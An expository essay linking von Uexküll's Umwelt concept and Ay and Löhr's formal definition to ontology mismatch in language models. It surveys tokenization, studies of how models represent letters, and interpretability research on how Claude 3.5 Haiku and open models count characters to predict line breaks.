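# The perceptual world of a language model and the problem of ontology mismatch

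## The Umwelt idea and what it would mean for a machine

An Umwelt (the ordinary German word for "environment") is the part of the world that an organism or system can distinguish and act on. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) gave the word this technical sense. He pointed out that an earthworm, a butterfly and a field mouse may share a meadow but respond to different things in it. Later writers applied the term to robots and artificial intelligence.

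A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and continues it. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT continuing "Elephants don't play" with "chess". The program works from human writing, and often from images and recordings that people made, rather than from direct contact with elephants. It may or may not divide the world into elephants, games and everything else as people do. Where it does not, there is an ontology mismatch, which means that a concept on one side has no faithful counterpart on the other.

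*Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* (Feiten, 2022) distinguishes two ways in which von Uexküll used the term "Umwelt". In the study of behaviour, an Umwelt is a set of features that a species' capacities for sensing and acting select from its surroundings. In von Uexküll's more speculative writing, it is a private stream of experience that no outsider can enter. Only the behavioural sense can be applied to machines without a theory of machine consciousness, and it is sufficient for studying a machine's concepts.

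### The tick

The standard example is the female tick, which von Uexküll (1934) describes in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*. She has no eyes, but after mating she climbs to the tip of a twig, guided by a general sensitivity to light in her skin, and waits. When she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, she lets go. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot, bores in and drinks her only meal of warm blood; if it is cold, she climbs back up. She cannot taste, and in experiments with artificial membranes, ticks drank any fluid of the right temperature.

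Each step is a loop, which von Uexküll called a functional circle. Something in the object acts on the senses, the animal responds, and the response changes what the animal senses next. Von Uexküll's *Wanderings through the Environments of Animals and Humans* (translated in 2010), another English version of the same book, describes three such circles in sequence for the tick. The smell of butyric acid makes the tick release her legs and fall. She lands on hair, and its touch replaces the smell as her guide. That touch makes her wander until she reaches bare skin, whose heat makes her start boring in. Each act cancels the cue that started it and brings the next cue within reach.

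A mammal's body gives off hundreds of stimuli, but a tick responds to only three. Von Uexküll thought this limited perception was an advantage because it makes the tick's behaviour certain, which matters more for the tick than a rich perceptual world. It also lets the tick wait a long time for a mammal. He reports that the Zoological Institute in Rostock kept ticks alive for 18 years without food.

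People have blind spots of the same kind. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, von Uexküll (1934) cites an experiment in which the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber set the two points of a compass a little over a centimetre apart on the nape of someone's neck. The person felt two points. As Weber moved the compass down the back, keeping the gap unchanged, the points seemed to draw together until the person felt only one. There, the person could not tell two points from one by touch, although the difference was measurable.

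### The Umwelt as a set of distinctions

In *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2018; journal version 2015), Ay and Löhr build a mathematical definition on this merging of states. Their model of the functional circle has four parts: the world, the agent's sensors, its internal state and its actuators, which it acts with. At each moment, the state of the world sets the probabilities of the sensor readings. The reading and the previous internal state set the probabilities of the new internal state, which sets those of the action. The action and the current state of the world together produce the next state of the world. An external observer can describe that world in full, but the agent has only its readings and its actions.

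A *distinction*, in their sense, is a set of world states for which the agent's internal state determines whether the world is in the set. An agent that can tell whether it is raining and whether it is windy can also tell whether it is raining or windy, and whether it is raining without wind. Distinctions therefore come in families closed under "not", "and" and "or", which mathematicians call σ-algebras. An agent that sorts the world into $n$ classes has $2^n$ distinctions, including the two trivial ones (everything and nothing).

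It remains to say which states belong in one class. Ay and Löhr put $w$ and $w'$ together when no course of action could ever separate them:

$$w \sim w' \iff P_S^{a}(w) = P_S^{a}(w') \ \text{ for every action sequence } a = (a_1, a_2, \dots)$$

Here $P_S^{a}(w)$ is the probability distribution over the whole series of sensor readings when the world starts in $w$ and the agent takes the actions $a$. The Umwelt is the family of distinctions that this test generates.

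A simple example shows the role of action. An agent has a camera above a box that may hold a coin and whose lid may be open or shut. Nobody else touches the box.

| State of the world | Camera reading now | Reading after the agent opens the lid |
|---|---|---|
| Open, coin inside | coin | coin |
| Shut, coin inside | lid | coin |
| Shut, empty | lid | bare floor |
| Open, empty | bare floor | bare floor |

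With only the camera, the agent has three classes, which allow eight distinctions. Whether there is a coin in the box is not one of them, because that would mean separating the first two rows from the third, and the camera always gives the same reading for the second and third rows. If the agent also has an arm, it can lift the lid, and the next reading will differ between those two rows. It then has four classes and sixteen distinctions, including whether there is a coin in the box, even though the camera has not changed.

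If a stranger opened the box from time to time, the future readings from the two shut states would differ even for an agent that did nothing. Ay and Löhr therefore grant an Umwelt to a purely passive observer, provided the world it watches is rich enough. They do not grant one to a blind actor, which changes the world but senses nothing. Its effects show up only in the distinctions that others make.

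A language model in its first stage of training is close to a passive observer. It learns to predict text that people wrote, and its outputs don't change what it reads next. In use, its outputs do affect its later inputs. Each word it writes is added to the text it works from, a question to the user brings an answer, and a model with access to a computer can run a program and read the result. On Ay and Löhr's definition, an Umwelt therefore belongs to the whole arrangement of model, inputs and tools, so the same network can have a wider Umwelt in one product than in another.

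The definition counts every distinction that the readings could support in principle, and Ay and Löhr leave open whether anything inside the agent actually makes a given distinction. The definition also allows an agent to predict its readings perfectly while being wrong about how the world produces them. They give the example of a passive observer whose sensor shows 0 or 1. From one starting state, the sensor produces a fair coin toss at every step. From another, the first reading is a toss, but the world then moves at random into one of two states, one of which always reads 0 and the other always 1, before it settles into tosses for good. The second reading is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the two histories have identical statistics. Someone who knows the mechanism can tell the starting states apart, but the agent cannot. Ay and Löhr prove that under fairly mild conditions (a compact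 set of world states, and mechanisms that vary continuously) such an agent can always work with a substitute mechanism that uses only its own distinctions and still predicts its readings perfectly.

### From Umwelt to ontology

Applying this to real systems requires some terms from machine learning. A *token* is a chunk of text, image or sound that a model receives as one unit of input, and a *modality* is a kind of input, such as text or sound. A *representation* is the vector (a list of numbers) of internal activity that the model produces for an input. A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the coin under the shut lid. An *ontology* is the set of things, properties and relations that an agent uses to model the world. For a person looking at the box, it would include the box, the lid, the coin and the relation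 of being inside.

An Umwelt does not determine an ontology. The agent with camera and arm might track two yes-or-no facts, whether the lid is open and whether there is a coin. A second agent with the same camera and arm might track whether the lid is open and whether the box "matches", where a box matches if it is open with a coin or shut without one. Both descriptions distinguish all four states and predict every reading equally well. But the second agent has no single item that stands for the coin. One has to work out whether there is a coin by checking whether the box is open and matches, or is shut and does not match. For the agent with only a camera, no combination of its distinctions picks out the coin.

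In Ay and Löhr's sketch of two agents in a common world, the agents can share some distinctions, and each can have others that its partner lacks. Given probabilities over world states, one can treat two distinctions as the same if they coincide with probability one. Ay and Löhr expect that two Umwelten will usually be similar but not identical, and they note that a measure of the distance between them would be needed. They point to candidates in the statistical literature but don't try any.

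Mismatch matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because people state goals and ask questions in their own concepts, which an agent may not share even if it is neither hostile nor stupid. The camera-only agent cannot distinguish keeping the coin in the box from keeping the lid shut. If someone tells it to keep the coin in the box, and a thief takes the coin and closes the lid, the agent's version of the goal is still satisfied. Asked afterwards whether the coin is safe, the agent can at best report on the lid. For the "matching" agent, a correct instruction and a correct answer both exist, but somebody has to find the formula that connects its concepts to the human concept.

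Saying that a system has a different Umwelt can mean three separate things: that it receives different inputs, that it finds different things relevant, or that it has different concepts. This makes it easy to assume that a different Umwelt implies different concepts. A language model differs from a person in its inputs because it receives tokens rather than light and sound. To illustrate differences in relevance, von Uexküll's *A Foray* compares the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. The gourmet could still notice the crumbs, but von Uexküll's followers disagreed about whether ignored things exist for an animal at all. Deely (2004), in *Semiotics and Jakob von Uexküll's concept of umwelt*, describes animals as sorting objects into those to seek, those to avoid and those that are safe to ignore. Deely holds, against von Uexküll's son Thure, that at least the higher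 animals can be aware of what they ignore. If Deely is right, creatures can differ in what matters to them without differing in what they can tell apart.

The third claim, that the system has different concepts, does not follow from its having different inputs. If a scale replaces the camera, the new agent receives weights instead of pictures, and none of its readings resembles any of the camera's. Yet it still distinguishes a box with a coin from a box without one, as a person does. Conversely, the "matching" agent has the same inputs as its partner but different concepts. We can therefore infer very little about a language model's concepts from the fact that its inputs are tokens. Concepts may still depend on inputs in practice. The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, for example, holds that systems represent things alike only to the extent that their inputs, goals and other constraints overlap,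 but this is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

### No body, no Umwelt?

Von Uexküll would have denied that a computer has an Umwelt. He complained that those who treat an animal as a bundle of tools for sensing and acting forget the subject who uses the tools. Ziemke and Sharkey (2001) set out his reasons in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*. A machine follows human rules, and only humans can change them. Machines do not grow, and they cannot repair themselves. A watchmaker makes the hands, springs and cogs first and then fits them together around a centre, whereas a newt develops outward from a single cell.

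Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, takes the Umwelt to be the world as an organism experiences it, and concludes that robots are only partly "situated" in their surroundings because they do not have such experience in the full sense. Barandiaran and Almendros reach a related conclusion about language models, though their subject is agency. They argue that a model is not the product of its own activity, generates no norms or goals of its own, and is only partly the lasting source of its interactions with its environment. They do grant it a "textual embodiment" in the writing that people trained it on.

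The argument that machines follow fixed, human-made rules has held up worst. Ziemke and Sharkey point out that robots which learn or evolve organise their own internal signs as they interact with an environment, often in forms that people cannot interpret. The same is true of a language model, whose programmers choose a training procedure but do not specify the features it produces. Learning does not, however, enable a machine to grow or repair itself. Deely questions Thure von Uexküll's boundary between living and lifeless nature, since plants are alive but, on the theory's own account, have no Umwelt.

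Von Uexküll himself addresses the question of experience. In the passage about the gourmet, he says that the researcher registers only that raisins serve as marks in the gourmet's environment and butyric acid in the tick's, and does not ask how the raisins taste or the acid smells to them. That is a functional notion, and a machine can satisfy it. Ay and Löhr likewise state that their distinctions do not imply conscious experience. Engineers already use the term this way. *Turning away from an anthropocentric view on robotics* applies Umwelt theory to a robotic lawnmower, and *Constructing the Umwelt* (2025) describes a planning system that, on the model of the tick and its butyric acid, keeps a sparse set of functional signs instead of reconstructing every pixel of a scene. Emmeche denies that the concept can be reduced to a purely functional one. If that is right, "set of available distinctions"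 can replace "Umwelt" without changing the question about concepts.

The objection that a machine has no needs is harder to answer. Von Uexküll says butyric acid becomes a mark for the tick because of its biological significance. Machines can have something similar. Ziemke and Sharkey describe Elmer and Elsie, two electronic tortoises that Walter built between 1948 and 1950, each with a photoelectric cell and a touch contact. Moderate light attracted them and bright light repelled them, but when their batteries ran low, the bright light of their hutch drew them in to recharge. The meaning of the same signal depended on what the machine lacked. A language model has no battery to recharge. Its training objective determines which distinctions it acquires, and it keeps roughly those that improve its predictions. This is a kind of relevance, but people chose the standard, and for Barandiaran and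 Almendros that is why a language model fails to be an autonomous agent. The objection therefore holds against applying von Uexküll's full biological concept to a language model, but not against applying the functional one. It does give a reason to expect differences between a model's Umwelt and an animal's. Hunger and injury force every animal to make certain distinctions, which a language model can learn only to the extent that they affected what people wrote.

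### Davidson against separate worlds

In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea that different minds could inhabit different conceptual worlds. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses this argument against the theorist M. Beatrice Fazi, who holds that a language model puts language together into a coherent whole and so has "a world" within it, without reference to the world outside. Fazi's example is that a model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare" but will not relate either word to childhood summers by the Mediterranean. Denson answers that a model with enough poems and memoirs from that coast might do no worse at this than most speakers of the two languages.

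Davidson treats a conceptual scheme as a language, or as a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so two schemes differ only where translation fails. If translation failed completely, an interpreter would have no grounds for thinking that the other party was using a language, because every test we have for whether something is a language depends on translating it into one we know. Davidson also rejects the idea that two schemes could organise the same raw experience in different ways, because no one can say what that experience is apart from any scheme, or what "organising" it means.

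If translation fails only in places, the interpreter can find the failures only by assuming that the other party shares most of the interpreter's beliefs. Even then, Davidson concluded, nothing requires the interpreter to attribute a strange sentence to a strange concept rather than a strange belief. (Quine's thesis that evidence never singles out one correct translation raises a related worry.) Denson finds the same dependence on shared background in everyday use of chatbots. Users can spot a "hallucination", a fluent statement that is false, because most of the output is about objects they already recognise.

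This seems right about total separation, and it counts against von Uexküll's claim that the belief in a single world for all living beings is an illusion. But *A Foray* also describes an animal's environment as "only a piece cut out of its surroundings", and those surroundings as simply the human environment. Ay and Löhr's definition keeps this more modest picture, with one world and several overlapping families of distinctions, so the agent with the arm and the agent without it face the same box.

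Ontology mismatch is a local failure, so the argument about total failure does not apply to it. The argument about partial failure is a real difficulty, at least for anyone who has only sentences as evidence. The box example provides other evidence, since the camera-only agent's readings stay the same whatever lies under the shut lid. No belief it could hold, true or false, would therefore keep track of the coin there. Researchers can get this sort of evidence about language models too, because they can find out what went in, alter an input and run the model again, and record the internal activity. Denson would object that vectors are not a language, so going from vectors to sentences is not translation. That may be right, but researchers can still test whether some pattern in the vectors reliably correlates with the presence of what people call a coin, without first deciding whether the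 vectors are a language.

Biologists can list what the tick misses because they can detect butyric acid and much that the tick cannot. Ay and Löhr's outer world is likewise the world as an external observer would describe it. If a machine made distinctions that no human makes, people would lack that observer's view when comparing its world with theirs. They would have to start from the distinctions they share with the machine and work from there toward the ones they don't.

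## Tokens: what a language model receives and what it reconstructs

Most language models receive text as a sequence of numbers rather than letter by letter. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each token with its number on that list. (Images go through a comparable step, with patches of the picture in place of chunks of text.) *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) describes fixed tokenizers as still typical of modern language models. What such a model can distinguish in a text depends partly on where the tokenizer cuts it and partly on how much the model can work out about what each token contains.

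### Byte-pair encoding

Developers usually make the list of tokens by byte-pair encoding, a procedure that began as a way of compressing text. It starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, part of a Hugging Face course, shows the procedure on a corpus with five different words.

| Stage | hug (×10) | pug (×5) | pun (×12) | bun (×4) | hugs (×5) | Most frequent pair |
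|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | h u g | p u g | p u n | b u n | h u g s | u + g (20) |
| After merge 1 | h ug | p ug | p u n | b u n | h ug s | u + n (16) |
| After merge 2 | h ug | p ug | p un | b un | h ug s | h + ug (15) |
| After merge 3 | hug | p ug | p un | b un | hug s | p + un (12) |

At the start, u stands directly before g 20 times: ten times in "hug" and five times each in "pug" and "hugs". This is the most common pair, so "ug" is added to the list as a new token. The second most common pair was p followed by u, with 17 occurrences, but five of those were in "pug", where p now stands before "ug". The most common pair is now u followed by n, so the second round adds "un". The third round adds "hug", and a fourth would add "pun". Developers stop when the list reaches the size they want.

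The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text. "Bug", which never occurred in the corpus, becomes "b" and "ug". The toy alphabet has no "m", so the tokenizer replaces the "m" in "mug" with a marker for "unknown". GPT-2's tokenizer avoids this by starting from the 256 possible bytes (the units in which computers store text) instead of from letters.

After three merges the list holds ten tokens: the seven letters, "ug", "un" and "hug". If we number them from 0, with the letters in alphabetical order, "hug" reaches the model as 9 and "pug" as 4, 7. The two words rhyme and differ by one letter, yet share no tokens.

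In real vocabularies, one word can correspond to many different tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists sixteen ways of writing "strawberry", with different capitals, spaces and punctuation, which GPT-4's tokenizer encodes using 22 different tokens. "Apple" has eleven entries in GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000. Tokenizers also vary between companies. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one tokenizer and nine in another, so two language models can receive quite different inputs from the same page.

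Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, call tokens the bridge from our world to the model's internal world. By Ay and Löhr's definition of an Umwelt, though, tokenization loses very little. A byte-level tokenizer can turn its numbers back into the exact text, so two texts that differ by a single letter never produce the same sequence. But the numbers don't preserve the resemblance between texts, so if two words that end alike become 9 and 4, 7, nothing in those numbers shows the shared ending. A model can learn about it only from how tokens occur in its training text, for instance where somebody misspells a word or spells it out. Zimmerman and colleagues cite Kaushal and Mahowald's proposal that irregular tokenization itself helps, because it splits related strings in different ways.

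### Letters inside tokens

The model replaces each token number with a learned vector, called an embedding, which a stack of layers then revises using the surrounding text. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) looked for spelling information at each of these stages in four models with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They showed each model three worked examples, then asked it to spell a single token of at least five letters, such as "libert". LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, but Amber-6.7B only 58.86%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time, and accuracy fell for later letters.

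Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes, small classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activity. From the embedding alone, a probe could identify the first letter with over 80% accuracy in three of the four models, but it did steadily worse on later letters. In Amber, it did poorly even on the first letter. In higher layers, accuracy dipped and then jumped at what they call a "breakthrough" layer, a little under halfway through LLaMA3-8B. In three of the four models, this is also the layer that draws most heavily on the token to be spelled. So a model apparently rebuilds most of a spelling when a task calls for it, rather than simply reading the letters off the embedding.

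Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, separated the two sources of knowledge in sixteen open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). They applied the same kind of probe to a word's own tokens, in a sentence that asks nothing about the word, and to the point where the model is about to answer a question about it. On the word's own tokens, the probe recovered the first, last and most frequent letter in all sixteen models, and did so better than a predictor given only the word's length and an unordered set of its letters. About 70% of this information was already in the embedding. The question added a second signal, which grew with model size, and that growth came from the later layers. In the smallest model, the answer position held less information about a word's last letter than the word's own tokens did, but in the 14-billion-parameter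 phi-4 it held more.

The two studies disagree somewhat about how much spelling an embedding contains. Hiraoka and Inui found little beyond the first letter, while Acharya and colleagues found the last letter as well. But Acharya and colleagues tested whole words, which may consist of several tokens, and they acknowledge that the last token of a test word can also occur in the words that trained the probe. The probe may therefore have learned which letter goes with which token, which it could do even if the model encoded no spelling. Both studies find that later layers reconstruct much of the spelling. Acharya and colleagues do not show that the models use the information their probes read. Hiraoka and Inui come closer to showing this. When they switched off the 100 most influential neurons for a given letter position in LLaMA3-8B, accuracy dropped substantially from the third letter on.

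Models are worse at answering questions about letters than at spelling. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) asked seven older models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, four kinds of question and told them to reply with only a number. The models averaged 50.3%.

| Question | Example | Average | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter occur? | s in "mississippi" (4) | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| How many different letters are there? | "balloon" (5) | 48.0% | 65.5% |
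| Where does a letter first occur, counting from 0? | e in "cheese" (2) | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Where does a letter last occur? | n in "cinnamon" (7) | 32.4% | 63.1% |

Uzan and Pinter found little support for the common claim that tokenization causes counting mistakes, such as finding two r's in "strawberry". Models counted a letter less accurately when it occurred more often (an average correlation of −0.31) and when the word was longer (−0.21), but their accuracy barely correlated with the number of tokens (−0.05). When GPT-4o had to find a letter's position, its accuracy correlated most strongly with the length of the token that contained the letter, at about −0.25. All these correlations are modest, so much of what makes a question hard for these models remains unexplained.

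Newer models do much better on short strings. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, but not the largest commercial systems. Four of the tasks were to give a string's length, say whether it contains a given letter, recognise a palindrome and pick the longest of several strings. After four worked examples, the configurations with at least 27 billion parameters scored 90% or better in 25 of 32 cases. Reasoning in writing before answering helped some models and hurt others. Every model nearly always failed to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a text of several hundred words, and the best score was 6.75%. A person could do this only by counting patiently, while a short computer program does it at once.

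Larni and colleagues make a stronger case that tokenization has an effect. They compared English words with random strings of the same length, and the models did better on the random strings in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a significant difference. Familiarity with English words should have had the opposite effect. The tokenizers cut random strings into pieces of 1.9 characters on average, against 3.2 for English, so the models receive more of a random string's letters separately. They also found that when models had no worked examples and did not reason first, accuracy in giving an English word's length fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. This evidence is weaker because words with more tokens are also longer, but it suggests that models have learned the lengths of many individual tokens and make mistakes when they have to combine them.

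A model that answers wrongly may still have the information it needs. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found that small open models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing on letter counting. Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly gave one fixed answer, typically "1". Yet, as the title indicates, early layers encode information about the count and later layers suppress it. In the previous section's terms, these models make the distinction internally, but it does not reach their answers.

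Supplying the spelling of tokens helps a model with letter-level tasks, but the model still has to learn to use it. Rabe and colleagues built the spelling into each token's embedding. They gave each of the 256 possible bytes a vector, marked each vector with the byte's position in the token, added up the vectors for the token's first 16 bytes, and averaged the result with the ordinary embedding. A model of roughly 800 million parameters that they trained this way counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the same model without the change. At naming the letter in a given position, it scored 16.2%, compared with 10.3%. Both models scored zero at spelling words backwards, and typically wrote them forwards.

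The added spelling also improved prediction of ordinary text, by about as much as 8% more computation would have. Rabe and colleagues found that this advantage did not shrink when they trained a smaller model on ten times the usual amount of data, even though more data gives a model more chances to learn spellings by itself. At least at that size, inferring the letters did not fully substitute for receiving them. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) takes a related approach, keeping the tokenizer but building information about bytes into the embedding.

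### Models that read bytes

A more radical solution is to drop the tokenizer and feed the model one byte at a time. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares byte-level models with ordinary ones on a set of letter puzzles. In five pairs of models, the ordinary ones correctly swapped two characters in a word 3% to 18% of the time, and the byte-level ones at least 99.5% of the time. Spelling gives the clearest evidence that the tokenizer is responsible. The ordinary models correctly spelled 52% to 82% of real words but at least 99% of random strings, presumably because a tokenizer breaks random strings into such small pieces that the model has little left to infer. The byte-level models spelled both almost perfectly.

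Byte-level models need more computation because the same text becomes a much longer sequence. Many are therefore hierarchical, which means they group bytes into larger units, do most of the processing on those units, and expand the result back into bytes at the end. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) found that this grouping brings back some of the earlier difficulty with characters. Pure byte models consistently beat hierarchical ones at manipulating characters, mainly because they can relate individual bytes to one another at every stage.

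Developers can also convert an existing model to work on bytes. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this to ordinary models with little extra training, and the results were strong on character tasks and competitive elsewhere. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a 27-billion-parameter model by replacing only the vocabulary and embeddings, then training the rest of the network further. The new model matched most of the original's abilities and gained the ability to manipulate characters, but it ran more slowly and lost part of its character-level knowledge.

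Most abilities survived, which suggests that much of what the network had learned did not depend on the particular tokens it received. A byte-level model receives letters directly, but it has to work out where words begin and end and which bytes belong together. A tokenizer would have provided some of that information.

### Where a line ends

The letters in a token are fixed, so a model could in principle memorise them. Line width is harder to work out, because it varies between documents and no token specifies it. Old emails, program code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, with a line break wherever the next word would not fit. A person writing on a card can see the edge approaching, but a model receives a line break as another number in the sequence. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles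 this problem.

Gurnee and colleagues give an example in which lines are limited to 50 characters. The last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so a line break has to come first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46. To get both cases right, the model needs the width of the earlier lines, the number of characters in the current line and the length of a word it has not yet written. The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and at every width the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

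The calculation begins with token lengths, which the embeddings contain. (Acharya and colleagues found no word lengths in their sixteen models beyond what their baseline could predict, but that baseline used the set of letters in a word, which already indicates much of its length.) Components called attention heads then add up the lengths. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, giving some more weight than others. Near the beginning of a line, a counting head puts its weight on the previous line break. After a certain number of tokens, it starts to spread the weight over the most recent tokens instead, so the weights reflect how many tokens the line contains so far. The head's output corresponds roughly to that number times the average token length, about four characters, with a correction when the recent tokens are longer or shorter than usual.

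Each head makes this switch at a different distance from the line break, so each gives information about a different stretch of the line. Five heads in the first layer together predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

To find out how the model represents the total, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its internal activity over all tokens that end at the first character of a line, then at the second, and so on up to 150. The 150 average vectors lie along a twisting curve, a little like a coiled spring, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. Ten features, which are recurring patterns of activity, cover overlapping stretches of the curve. Each is active over a certain range of counts, and the ranges widen as the counts grow. The researchers compare the features to place cells, neurons in a mouse's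 brain that fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

On a straight line, 150 points would either be too close together to tell apart reliably or stretch so far that the largest counts would need enormous vectors. Giving each count its own direction would avoid this but would take 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise between the two, and the model can also rotate it, which matters for the next step.

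The model has to compare the count with the width of the line, which it represents at the line-break tokens on a similar curve. An attention head decides how much weight to give an earlier token by multiplying two transformed vectors:

$$\text{score}(i,k) = (W_Q\,c_i)\cdot(W_K\,w_k)$$

Here $c_i$ is the vector for a count of $i$ characters, $w_k$ is the vector for a width of $k$, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are two of the head's matrices. In the heads that detect the end of a line, these matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that the score is highest when $k$ is slightly larger than $i$. The head therefore responds strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. One-dimensional vectors would not work, because their product would grow with both numbers and have no peak near the edge.

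One such head is not precise enough. Gurnee and colleagues describe one that gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model uses several heads, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs separates all the values that matter. Late in the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the likely next word vary in directions almost at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary in three dimensions separated places with a line break from places without one fairly well (an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

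So far this is a description of patterns, and a pattern might accompany the behaviour without causing it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first deleted the dimensions that carry the count, in one early layer. The model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They then altered the count itself in the aluminum example. They subtracted the average activity for the true count, $\mu_{42}$, and added the average for some other count $c$:

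$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

The text stayed the same, but the model now broke or continued the line according to the substituted count. Changing the count within the six dimensions, across three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the model uses the count for the purpose the researchers attributed to it.

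The researchers first used probes to look for variables they had thought of themselves, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had been looking for a mixture of token position and line width, whereas the model represents the character count and the line width separately. They got further only after an automatic method had broken the model's activity down into features without being told what to look for. Even in a task this simple, the researchers' first idea of the relevant variables did not match the variables the model used. Those variables were easy for people to understand once the researchers had found them.

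### The "@@" illusion

The mechanism can fail in a way that Gurnee and colleagues compare to an optical illusion. In a git diff, a format for recording changes to files, "@@" sets off a header, and a line's content may start after it. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@" when it is present. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example, where it has no such meaning, without changing the line's length. The heads divided their attention between the line break and the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the new line break properly.

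To check whether any odd insertion would do this, they tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same two places. Before any insertion, the model gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered it moderately and left the line break as the most likely continuation. A few lowered it much more, and most of these, such as ">>" and "}}", look like program code. Pairs that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to disturb the prediction more. The illusion also affected the model's answers when it was asked explicitly which of two lines was shorter.

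This result bears on whether the model's concept of line length is the same as ours. The two agree closely in ordinary prose but differ after "@@". The model may share our concept and make a mistake in applying it, or it may track something slightly different, such as the distance from the last mark that begins a line, which equals line length in nearly all text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model misapplies a habit, so that a cue useful in diffs disrupts the count elsewhere. The comparison with human vision favours that reading, since arrowheads at the ends of a line make people misjudge its length, and this doesn't show that they lack the concept of length. However, people can correct themselves with a ruler. The experiment did not test whether the model would correct its estimate in a similar way, for instance by counting the characters one at a time.

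### The same count in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated part of the study with models that anyone can examine. They wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of at most 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted a line break where one was due, and trained probes to read the position in the line from each layer.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe for position ($R^2$) | Layer of best probe |
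|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 0.363 | 6 |

The curve also appeared in the models that did well, but it was flatter than in Claude, with three dimensions rather than six holding at least 93.9% of the variance. It was clearest in somewhat later layers than in Claude, and never in the first two. Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on the models' activity or test the illusion, so Claude 3.5 Haiku is still the only model with evidence that the count causes the line breaks.

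Their results also show why that evidence is needed. Position was slightly easier to read from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, yet the larger model predicted far more of the line breaks. A model can evidently contain a usable count without using it well, perhaps because it estimates the line width badly or cannot guess the next word. Conversely, the Gemma-3 models predicted between 63.9% and 75.1% of line breaks, although the best probe on one of them, Gemma-3-4B, reached an $R^2$ of only 0.491.

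Model size does not explain the results. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, predicted 19.7% of the line breaks, while Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% with fewer parameters. Sinii and Balagansky attribute the gap mainly to the training data and how much formatted text it contained. This explanation is plausible but not certain, since the two model families also differ in other ways. Training the same model twice, once with wrapped text and once without, would be a cleaner test.

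### What training rewards

If this account of the training data is right, models learn to count characters where counting helps them predict text. In wrapped text, the position of every line break depends on the number of characters in the line, so a model that keeps count makes better predictions. But a model can predict almost all ordinary prose without knowing how many r's there are in "strawberry", and the few texts that discuss such things give it little practice. This would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku has an elaborate mechanism for counting characters in a line, while much larger models, such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama in CharBench, had trouble with letters in a word.

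The rule also fits the precision of the two abilities. The probes for Claude's character count are typically off by about five characters. An approximate count is often enough to tell that a line is nearly full, so it still improves the prediction, but a letter count that is off by one is wrong.

So the absence of something from a model's input does not show that the model lacks the concept. The line width, like the coin under the shut lid, appears in no single reading, but it affects later ones, so training rewards a model for keeping track of it. If the developers had removed every line break from the training text, documents that differed only in their original width would have produced identical tokens, and on Ay and Löhr's definition a model of any size would have been unable to tell them apart.

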